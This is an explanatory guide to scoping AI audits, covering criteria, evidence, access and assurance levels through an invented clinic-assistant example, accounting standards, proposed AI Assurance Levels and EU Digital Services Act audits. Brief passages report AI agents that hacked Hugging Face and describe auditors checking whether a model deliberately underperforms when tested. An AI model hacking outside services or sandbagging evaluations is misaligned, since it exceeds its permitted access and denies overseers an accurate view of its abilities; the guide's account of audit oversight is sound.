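# Scoping an AI Audit by Its Criteria, Evidence, Access and Level of Assurance

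## What an AI audit is and the four choices that shape it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, in which an independent person compares evidence with stated requirements and reports a conclusion. Companies commission audits to check their own products, customers commission them before they buy, and regulators use them to enforce laws. Long before AI, accountants audited company accounts and safety inspectors audited factories. Two general standards from this earlier auditing work provide a vocabulary that fits AI well.

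The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. ISAE 3000, which accountants use when they give assurance about anything other than past financial statements, focuses on whom the work is for rather than how the auditor works. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the purpose of such work is to raise the confidence of people who will use the result and who are not themselves responsible for the thing examined.

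### The parts of an audit

In an invented example, a group of clinics runs an AI assistant that answers messages from patients. The assistant receives 1,500 messages a day, about 1% of which describe an emergency, and it must pass every emergency to a nurse.

An audit of this assistant involves three parties. The clinic group is the responsible party, because it answers for the assistant. The auditor (the "practitioner" in ISAE 3000) gathers and judges the evidence. The users are the people who will rely on the result, such as the board deciding whether to release the assistant. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, either the responsible party or the users may hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. If the auditor cannot name the users in advance, ICAEW advises taking the work only when a typical user can be identified,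 because otherwise the auditor may be unable to tell whether the criteria are suitable. For example, a hospital board and a patient would want different questions answered about the same assistant.

The subject matter is whatever the auditor examines. It may be a model, a complete system in one configuration, a process or a whole organisation, and the choice can affect what the audit finds. Suppose the clinics' language model recognises a heart attack correctly, but the software around it sends the alert to an inbox that nobody reads. An audit of the system would find this fault, which an audit of the model alone would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, calls it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole.

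The criteria are the requirements, thresholds or claims against which the auditor judges the subject matter. ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and can be verified. For example, an engineer's remark that the tests went fine becomes useful once the auditor can find the test log. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then weighs all the findings together to reach a conclusion. The scope states which version of the assistant, which period, and which criteria and procedures the audit covers, and what the auditor left out.

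Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, as ISAE 3000 uses the term, someone other than the auditor does it. The clinic group might report that its assistant caught 97% of emergencies in its own tests, and the auditor would check whether that report is materially wrong. In a direct engagement, the auditor takes the measurement. Both kinds of report can carry the same headline figure, so readers should find out who measured it.

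### Evaluations, red-team exercises and certificates

Most tests of AI systems are evaluations, though people often call any such test an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that operates it. Suppose that the clinic group sends its assistant 300 made-up emergency messages and the assistant passes 291 of them, or 97%, to a nurse. At 15 emergencies a day, a 3% miss rate would mean roughly one missed emergency every two days. Most people would find that alarming, but the evaluation includes no standard for judging whether it is acceptable.

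An audit adds the standard and a judgement about the evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that tests can produce observations about behaviour under particular conditions, whereas an audit has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective and make the limits of that judgement explicit. An auditor looking at the 300 messages would want to know whether real patients write like that and whether the clinics tested the version they mean to release.

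Laws can use the word "audit" more loosely. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a "bias audit" within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) goes through the rules in detail. The auditor must calculate figures such as selection rates and impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) for sex, race and ethnicity, and need not assess anything further. A tool with poor ratios still counts as audited. By the definitions above, this bias audit is closer to an evaluation by an independent evaluator. Accountants use the term "agreed-upon procedures" for jobs in which they carry out a list of steps and report what they found without a conclusion. ISAE 3000 excludes these jobs from assurance work.

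In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system to find inputs that make it fail. The practice comes from software security, and Cen and Alur note that it has become popular for generative AI, though questions remain about how well it works there. If a red team finds that the assistant ignores chest pain whenever the patient jokes about it, the clinics learn that this failure can happen, but not how often patients write that way. One such message is still enough to refute the claim that the assistant passes every emergency to a nurse. A red team that finds no failures in a week establishes less, because the result depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were.

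Certification is a decision that follows an audit. An organisation can, for example, obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management system it uses to govern its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that the certifier issues the certificate once the organisation has dealt with any failures to meet the standard. The certificate is valid for three years, with shorter surveillance audits at 12-month intervals in the second and third. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers initial certification, surveillance, suspension and withdrawal, according to iTeh Standards, a seller of standards. The certificate covers the management system, so a clinic group could hold one and still run an AI assistant that misses emergencies.

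### Auditing the technology and auditing the process

The audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a process audit, which examines how an organisation builds, tests and monitors its AI. A technology audit examines how the system behaves, usually by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. At the clinics, a technology auditor would send the assistant emergency messages. A process auditor would ask who reviews a missed emergency, then check the records to see whether those reviews took place.

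Neither kind of audit can replace the other. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Somebody therefore has to test the finished model to establish how it behaves, even if the development records are good. But testing the model's outputs cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice.

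Cen and Alur use Facebook's News Feed as an example of what examining the process might catch. Around 2017, one of the goals that engineers had set for the ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it. That is speculative, but an auditor could have read the weighting directly, which is hard to do from the posts in a user's feed.

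Process evidence matters more the longer a conclusion has to hold. A test result applies to the version the auditor tested, but the clinics may install a new version next month. To judge whether they will test that one properly, the auditor needs evidence about their process.

### Who does the auditing

ISO's terms sort audits by the auditor's relation to the audited organisation. An organisation conducts a first-party audit of itself, or has someone conduct it on its behalf. Customers and others with an interest in the organisation conduct second-party audits. Independent bodies such as certifiers and government agencies conduct third-party audits. Cen and Alur instead speak of internal, external and third-party auditors, and they reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. The same auditor can end up with different labels:

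| Who audits | ISO's term | Cen and Alur's term |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic group's own audit team | First-party (internal) | Internal |
| The clinic group, auditing the company that supplies its model | Second-party | Third-party |
| A certification body that the clinic group pays | Third-party | External |
| A government regulator | Third-party | Third-party |

For Brundage and colleagues, a third-party auditor can still take its fee from the company it audits. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and the field to explore other ways of paying for audits. They also observe that AI developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on non-public information.

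More independent auditors generally have less access to the system they are auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. Internal auditors, however, can ask colleagues directly for the system's logs. At the other extreme, some auditors work without telling the audited organisation, and so have minimal access to its system. An outside auditor can also lose independence by advising the client. ICAEW warns of a "self-review threat" when auditors audit work they previously advised on, and says they should not help design controls they will later assess.

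### The four choices

Once the parties and the subject matter are clear, four choices determine how large the audit is, what it costs and what the auditor may conclude.

The criteria are what must be true for the system to pass the audit, for example that every emergency message reaches a nurse within two minutes. The evidence is the records, tests, observations and statements that bear on the criteria. For example, a nurse could read a sample of the messages that the assistant did not pass on and look for emergencies. Access is what the auditor may see and do, from sending messages and reading the replies to inspecting the model's internals or the clinics' files. An auditor who may only send messages and read the replies cannot find out whether last month's real emergencies reached a nurse. The assurance level is how confident the auditor must be before stating the conclusion. It takes less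 work to support "we found no sign of missed emergencies" than "the assistant meets the requirement".

Changing one choice can change the whole job. Here are three audits of the clinics' assistant that differ only in their criteria:

- The assistant passes at least 99% of emergency messages to a nurse. The auditor needs a set of realistic emergency messages and a way to send them, and might finish in days.
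- The assistant complies with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, supposing that it counts as one. The auditor also needs technical documentation, risk-management records, system logs and a lawyer.
- The assistant is safe. The auditor cannot begin until somebody decides which harms count.

The legal audit is harder than just working through a longer checklist. Owotogbe and colleagues summarise Article 15 of the Act as requiring a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That requirement sets no numeric threshold, so the auditor must decide what level is appropriate for a clinic before testing anything.

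"Safety" is wider still. Brundage and colleagues divide the safety and security risks of frontier AI into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on an AI system. For the clinics, these might be patients tricking the assistant into approving a prescription, wrong advice about a dose, theft of medical messages, and lonely patients writing to the assistant instead of seeing a doctor. No single test covers all four, and probably no single auditor has the expertise to assess them all.

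### How the choices depend on one another

The criteria determine what evidence the auditor needs, and the level of assurance determines how much. The auditor's access limits what evidence they can obtain.

The New York hiring law illustrates how criteria and evidence connect. Its rules require historical data from real use of the tool and allow test data only where the historical data are too few for a statistically significant result. They also bar auditors from using guessed or inferred demographic data. As Cen and Alur point out, an employer that never recorded its applicants' race or sex may therefore hold thousands of applications and still lack the evidence the audit needs. The rules leave other questions open, including what "statistically significant" means and whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and auditors who answer them differently can reach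 different results. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Once the parties have fixed the test's parameters, they can use statistics to work out what evidence it requires.

In the clinics' case, suppose the auditor wants 300 real emergencies to check the 99% threshold. At 15 a day, that takes 20 days of messages. If the clinics will release only one week of logs, the auditor can expect about 105 emergencies, scattered among 10,500 messages that someone has to read. The auditor cannot report the original conclusion on about a third of the evidence, but can press for more access, supplement the logs with made-up messages and limit the criterion to behaviour in tests, or accept a lower assurance level and word the conclusion more weakly.

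It is better to discover such a shortfall before the work starts. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may accept an assurance engagement only if they expect to obtain the evidence needed for their conclusion. If the client's restrictions will probably prevent the auditor from reaching any conclusion, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to cost more and take longer as the assurance level rises, because the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly. They argue that access should grow in proportion. The level of assurance the clinics need therefore depends largely on what the board plans to do with the result. Showing the assistant to colleagues while a nurse watches every reply requires much less certainty than releasing it to patients, and the board should say which it plans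 to do before anyone starts counting messages.

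## Deciding how sure the conclusion must be

Any audit can end in a wrong "pass", where the auditor reports that a system meets the criteria when it does not. More work makes this less likely but never impossible, so somebody has to decide how large a chance of error is tolerable.

### From the decision to the level

Suppose the clinics' assistant should pass 99% of emergencies to a nurse but passes only 95%, and the auditor doesn't notice. At 15 emergencies a day, the assistant will miss an average of 0.6 more a day than it should. If the clinics release it and take 30 days to discover the fault, it will have missed about 18 more emergencies than the board agreed to accept, and some of those patients may have died. If the clinics only show the assistant to colleagues while a nurse reads every message, the same audit error will cause them some embarrassment.

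These steps lead from an estimate like this one to a level of assurance:

1. Name the decision and the people who will make it. If they know which checks they want and can interpret the results themselves, they may not need a conclusion from the auditor at all.
2. Estimate what a wrong pass would cost: how many people it would harm, how badly, and how long the harm would continue before anyone noticed.
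3. Ask whether anyone could undo the harm. The clinics can switch the assistant off in minutes, but that does not help a patient whose heart attack went untreated.
4. Ask what other safeguards would catch a fault, and whether the audited organisation has a reason to hide one.
5. Choose limited assurance if the harm would be small or reversible, or if another safeguard would stop most of it. Choose reasonable assurance if the harm would be grave and permanent and people will rely mainly on the audit.
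6. Check that the auditor can get enough evidence for that level. If not, make the decision smaller, for example by releasing the assistant at one clinic with a nurse reading every message.

This is a rule of thumb, and a law or contract may override it. Brundage and colleagues reason similarly about frontier AI companies. They consider lower assurance appropriate where audit errors would do less damage, and higher assurance where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

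### Three kinds of engagement

Accountants have standard names for the options. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) covers limited and reasonable assurance in ISAE 3000 and agreed-upon procedures in a separate standard, ISRS 4400.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client must acknowledge that the agreed steps suit the purpose. The accountant carries them out and reports the results, but the engagement does not include checking whether the clinics' 300 test messages resemble what patients write, or whether 97% is good enough. The accountant must state in the report that it gives no opinion or conclusion, so readers have to draw their own conclusions.

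In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk of reaching a wrong conclusion than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The auditor identifies the areas where a material error (one large enough to affect the users' decisions) is likely, and concentrates on them. Much of the work is usually asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures. If something suggests a material error, the auditor must investigate until the matter is settled. The conclusion is worded negatively, typically beginning "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe".

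For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. To do this, the auditor assesses the risks in more depth, designs procedures to address each one, and tests any internal controls they intend to rely on. The auditor can then say that the criteria are met "in all material respects".

For the clinics, the three jobs might look like this:

| | Agreed-upon procedures | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
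|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Send the 300 agreed messages and count the alerts | Interview staff, read test reports and complaints, check some results, and follow up anything suspicious | Also repeat the tests, check that the messages are realistic, trace real emergencies to a nurse, and test the alert system |
| Wording | "The assistant passed 291 of the 300 messages to a nurse." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the assistant does not meet the 99% requirement." | "In our opinion, the assistant meets the 99% requirement in all material respects." |

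Limited assurance covers a wide range. ISAE 3000 requires it to be meaningful to users, but one auditor may do little more than that while another stops just short of reasonable assurance, and both will use the same negative wording, that they found nothing wrong. The report must therefore summarise the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. A board that reads only the conclusion could easily assume that the auditor checked everything.

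### The audit risk model

Auditors of company accounts have a formula for working out how thorough they need to be:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a material fault arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor fails to catch it as well. Audit risk is the chance that all three happen, so that a fault exists and the auditor passes the system anyway. The auditor can estimate the first two risks but can change only detection risk, by doing more or better work. Rearranging the formula gives the most detection risk that the auditor can allow:

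**detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)**

Suppose inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5, which multiply to 0.4. If the board tolerates an audit risk of 5%, the auditor can allow a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%. The allowable detection risk rises to 50% if the board tolerates an audit risk of 20%.

Of 1,000 assistants like the clinics' one, 800 would start with a serious fault. Their owners would find and fix half of these faults, leaving 400. The auditor could miss up to 50 of those under the stricter tolerance and up to 200 under the looser one.

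These figures are illustrative. The IAASB's standards attach no percentages to limited or reasonable assurance, and the auditor of a new AI system has little history from which to estimate inherent risk. Many auditors rate each risk as high, medium or low instead. The arithmetic still shows how the parts interact. For example, if the auditor has not tested the clinics' own checks, the cautious choice is to give them no credit and set control risk at 1. The permitted detection risk then falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, so the auditor has to do more direct testing.

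With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of passes can be wrong. Of the 1,000 assistants, 600 reach the auditor without a serious fault. If the auditor passes all of those and 50 with serious faults, 50 of the 650 passes are wrong, or about 1 in 13. Under the looser tolerance, 200 of 800 passes are wrong, or 1 in 4. A board deciding whether to trust a pass probably cares more about these figures than about the audit risk.

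Multiplying the risks this way is correct only if they are independent, which they may not be. The faults that the clinics' checks miss tend to be hard to detect. If the clinics did not test messages in which patients joke about chest pain, and the auditor borrows their test messages, both will miss the same fault. Suppose the auditor misses 12.5% of faults in general but 25% of those that the clinics have already missed. The true audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%, which is twice what the board agreed to. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing new test messages.

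### The AI Assurance Levels

Accountants' two levels of assurance describe how likely the auditor is to be wrong. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI developers, which also specifies how far the auditor relies on the company's word. Their cost estimates are, as they acknowledge, loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
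|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

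At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on one system for dangerous capabilities, makes some attempts to break its safeguards, reads the documents the company provides, and interviews key staff about how the company governs itself. This can reveal dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss capabilities that only expert prompting brings out, systems the company has not disclosed, and rules that staff ignore. The auditor accepts many of the company's written representations at face value. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who spends three weeks testing a system and reports finding no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

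AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model deliberately underperforms when tested, and confirm that the model they are testing is the one in use. They also compare release records with what staff tell them. They can therefore catch negligence, cherry-picked results, basic security failures and, in the areas they examine, differences between policy and practice. For example, an auditor might report that it reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this deployment. The auditor could still miss problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

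At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors continuously monitor the company's models and computing power, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run. They could report, for example, that their records of computing use rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. They could still miss concealment that involves collusion among several parties, tampering with the monitoring equipment or compromised hardware. Brundage and colleagues would not let the audited company pay for this work.

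AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a company or state that is determined to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should find even fairly small hidden training runs. They might conclude that a company has complied with restrictions on training a model for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. A cheater could still escape detection by using an entirely new method or exploiting an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China.

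They want every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. The clinic group does not develop frontier models, so these durations and prices do not apply to it. Its board can still ask which of the clinics' statements the auditor will check and which it will accept without checking.

### What has happened to the forecasts

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the deep, months-long audits required at AAL-2 and above as the broadest audit scope yet proposed. Companies had begun to grant this kind of access by early December 2026, somewhat later than forecast, but none of the engagements below fully fits the description of AAL-2.

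AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026. The model ran in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the testers could not inspect all the code, Google's own services verified part of the set-up, and nobody published a score. The pilot makes deep access easier to grant, but it covered one small model and did not examine the company's practices.

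Another investigation that August had closer access to a company. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how its AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research notes that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which an outsider would want to know.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Five days later, METR published a review it had done under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe this work as relatively lightweight.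 They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although they say its feedback did not change their conclusions. The two arrangements could support very different levels of assurance, even though they involve the same company and evaluator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

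The forecast for AAL-2 was therefore a little early. The forecast for AAL-3 looks doubtful, because early 2027 is only weeks away and the field still lacks people and agreed methods. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Chiodo also worries that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will befriend them and find it harder to criticise the company.

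Demand for AI audits is growing. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. AI companies promised in a White House accord of September 2026 to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The objection seems right, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

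### When the law sets the level: the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) specifies the level of assurance. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The audits cover duties such as handling complaints, explaining recommendation algorithms and managing risks to society. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the audit requirement now applies to an AI chatbot.

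Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which contains the detailed audit rules, calls for reasonable assurance. Its fourth recital, which Lexaris reproduces, describes this as "a high, but not absolute, level of confidence" that the audit has not missed any misstatements. Under the draft rules, auditors also had to consider inherent, control and detection risk, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024).

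Auditors can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Even a negative opinion requires reasonable assurance that the platform has failed to comply, so an auditor who cannot be reasonably sure either way has no suitable opinion to give.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms and search engines. For the second round, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared 23 reports. KPMG is itself one of the main DSA auditors. It found that 19 services had negative overall opinions, while Snapchat's was positive with comments and Stripchat's was fully positive. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The results look much better duty by duty:

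| Opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages in each column add up to 100 but leave out duties on which the auditor could not reach a conclusion. An auditor who replaces a negative opinion with no opinion therefore improves the totals, even if the platform has changed nothing.

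Something like this happened at X, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). In the first round, auditors declined to conclude on the risk-management duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group of audit firms had advised this, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them, and cites a legal scholar who doubts that the law permits such refusals. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the group's advice and gave negative opinions. X did not implement FTI's recommendations on those duties. For the second round it hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

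Even then the auditors were inconsistent. KPMG notes that X received an overall negative opinion in the second round because of the number of open investigations, although none of its individual opinions was negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. At Zalando, a clothing retailer, the auditors lacked evidence. The company often had controls, but the auditors never found them sufficient to support an opinion, so they had to test the outcomes directly. In some cases they still could not reach a conclusion. In terms of the audit risk model, control risk was too high, and the auditors could not always compensate by reducing detection risk.

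Setting the level of assurance in law gave auditors a common target, but it could not provide the missing evidence or make vague duties precise. The DSA's central risk-management articles require platforms to identify and reduce risks to matters such as fundamental rights and civic discourse, but there are no settled benchmarks for doing so. Albert found that most auditors responded by checking procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, although a platform could follow such procedures and still underestimate the risk.

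### The case against high assurance

The most obvious objection is cost. Even Desai, who sells such work, warns that smaller developers could be priced out if assurance becomes too expensive. A clinic group might also prevent more harm by spending the money on another nurse to read messages than on an auditor.

High assurance takes time as well, and AI systems change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a four-month audit could end after the company has replaced the model. If the clinics' assistant would get patients help sooner than the present system does, every month of auditing also delays that help.

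The harm from false comfort is harder to estimate. Reasonable assurance that a platform meets a weak benchmark sounds more impressive than an admission that nobody knows how to measure the risk. EurLexa's text of the audit rules refers to "benchmarks provided by the audited provider", so a DSA auditor may be very sure that a platform met a standard the platform set itself. Readers may not notice who set the standard. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round of documents, published at the end of 2026, as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

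Supporters of high assurance reply that a light audit cannot find certain faults, however carefully the auditor words the conclusion. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but it does identify a kind of error that a few weeks of pre-release testing would miss. A light audit also gives little protection against a company that lies.

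The objection about speed applies mainly to the model. In the comparison by Gomez and colleagues, model audits cost more and go out of date sooner than any other kind, including governance audits. An organisation could therefore pay for deep assurance about who may approve a release and how it investigates incidents, then run quicker tests on each new version of the model.

Weak criteria are a more serious problem, because the auditor can't fix them by doing more work. Some firm conclusions are still possible, though. FTI's audit of X applied the same open-ended articles as the other audits, and it still found that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks and then failed to produce it. An auditor can be sure that a required document is missing without knowing exactly what it should contain. A firm pass is harder to give, because the auditor would need to know what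 counts as enough.

The clinics can choose the level of assurance separately for each claim. They could ask for reasonable assurance that the assistant passes at least 99% of emergency messages to a nurse within two minutes, because an auditor can test that. For the claim that the assistant does not make lonely patients dependent on it, they might commission agreed-upon procedures, such as counting how often the same patients write at night, and leave the conclusion open until someone can define how much dependence is too much.

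## Choosing the criteria

Somebody has to write a suitable criterion before an auditor can test whether the assistant makes lonely patients dependent on it. ISAE 3000 sets out five tests of suitability, and ICAEW's guidance explains them. According to ICAEW, a criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, which is the lower level.

### The five tests

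The table applies each test to a tempting but bad criterion, "the assistant is safe".

| Test | What it requires | Why "the assistant is safe" fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusion helps the users make their decision | The board wants to know about patients, but "safe" could refer to data security |
| Completeness | The criterion omits nothing that could affect the conclusion | It names no harms, so nobody can tell whether one is missing |
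| Reliability | Similarly qualified auditors get reasonably consistent results | One auditor might test emergencies and another might test advice about doses |
| Neutrality | The conclusion is free from bias | The clinics can pick whichever meaning of "safe" the assistant satisfies |
| Understandability | Readers do not interpret the conclusion in very different ways | A patient may take it as a promise that the assistant never makes mistakes |

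Auditors use professional judgement to decide how much weight each test deserves. Two criteria for the same thing can produce different results. In ICAEW's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases.

The users must also be able to see the criteria. If they appear only in a private contract, the auditor has to restrict who receives the report, because other readers would not know which criteria the assistant had met.

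### Rewriting "the assistant is safe"

Suppose the board starts with the harm it fears most and writes this criterion: "The assistant passes emergencies to a nurse." An auditor could begin testing against it, but two auditors might still disagree about the result, so the board has four more things to settle.

The first is the population, meaning the messages that count as emergencies. It is safer for the board to include a message if either of two nurses, reading it separately, thinks the patient needs care within an hour. If both nurses had to think so, every message on which they disagree would drop out, and those may be the hardest for the assistant.

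The next choice is the threshold. At 15 emergencies a day, a 99% requirement allows about one missed emergency a week. Stating the threshold as missed emergencies per week lets the board check that it is the one they intended.

The conditions include the assistant's version and settings, the languages patients write in, the time of day and how quickly the alert must arrive, since an assistant that works well in English at noon may fail in Spanish at midnight.

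Finally, the board has to consider severity. Under a 99% threshold, all misses count equally, so an assistant that missed every stroke could pass if strokes made up less than 1% of emergencies. The board can list the emergencies in which a short delay could be fatal, and fail the assistant if it misses a single one.

There is still a loophole. An assistant that forwarded all 1,500 daily messages to a nurse would catch every emergency and be useless. The board therefore needs a limit on false alarms. If it allows alerts on 5% of the other 1,485 messages, nurses will read about 74 false alarms a day along with the 15 real emergencies. The criterion might end up like this:

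> The release version of the assistant alerts a nurse within two minutes to at least 99% of the patient messages that either of two nurses judges to need care within an hour. It does so at any hour, in English or Spanish. In testing, it misses no message that describes a suspected heart attack, a suspected stroke or an intention to commit suicide. It raises an alert on no more than 5% of other messages.

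This criterion covers much less than "the assistant is safe." It leaves out wrong doses, stolen data and dependence, so the auditor's report should be about emergency alerts, and the clinics should not advertise it as a finding that the assistant is safe.

Laws often need the same treatment. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with the wording. If they could, the law is probably too vague to serve as the criterion on its own. The organisation then writes down how it has applied the law to itself, and the auditor uses both the law and that written account as criteria. For example, the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the clinics might write that they take this to mean 99%. That makes the audit possible, but it also lets the clinics choose the number they are audited against.

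### From open inquiry to a single fixed test

The rewritten criterion suits a board that already knows what it is afraid of. Other audits begin with less knowledge. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit that works on civil rights, arranges assessments from the broadest question to the narrowest:

| Scope | What the clinics might do | What it can find | What it may miss |
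|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Spend a week with nurses and patients, looking for any harm | Harms nobody had thought of | Known harms that the investigators lack the time, skill or wish to pursue |
| Structured | Work through a published list of AI harms | Familiar harms, on a list that other teams can share | Harms missing from the list |
| Focused | Study missed emergencies through tests, records and interviews | Why the assistant misses them | Other harms, and aspects of this one that the chosen methods overlook |
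| Specific | Measure the share of test emergencies that reach a nurse | Whether the assistant meets a threshold | Everything the measurement leaves out |

Bogen describes an open-ended study of an AI system that developers and social scientists were introducing into a hospital. The study showed how much the system relied on nurses to interpret its recommendations and pass them on, which a test of the system's accuracy would not have revealed.

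The Gender Shades study used a specific criterion, comparing how often commercial systems misidentified people's gender from their faces across combinations of gender and skin tone. The researchers credit this narrow approach with persuading three major companies to reduce the disparities substantially. A published error rate is harder for a company to dispute than a claim that its product is unjust.

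Organisations can abuse both exploratory and specific assessments. In an exploratory assessment, an organisation is largely free to avoid embarrassing topics, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it looked hard enough. In a specific one, it can choose a flattering metric, or optimise the metric while neglecting the underlying problem. Bogen recommends wide inquiry for new or general-purpose technology and warns against settling on a metric too soon.

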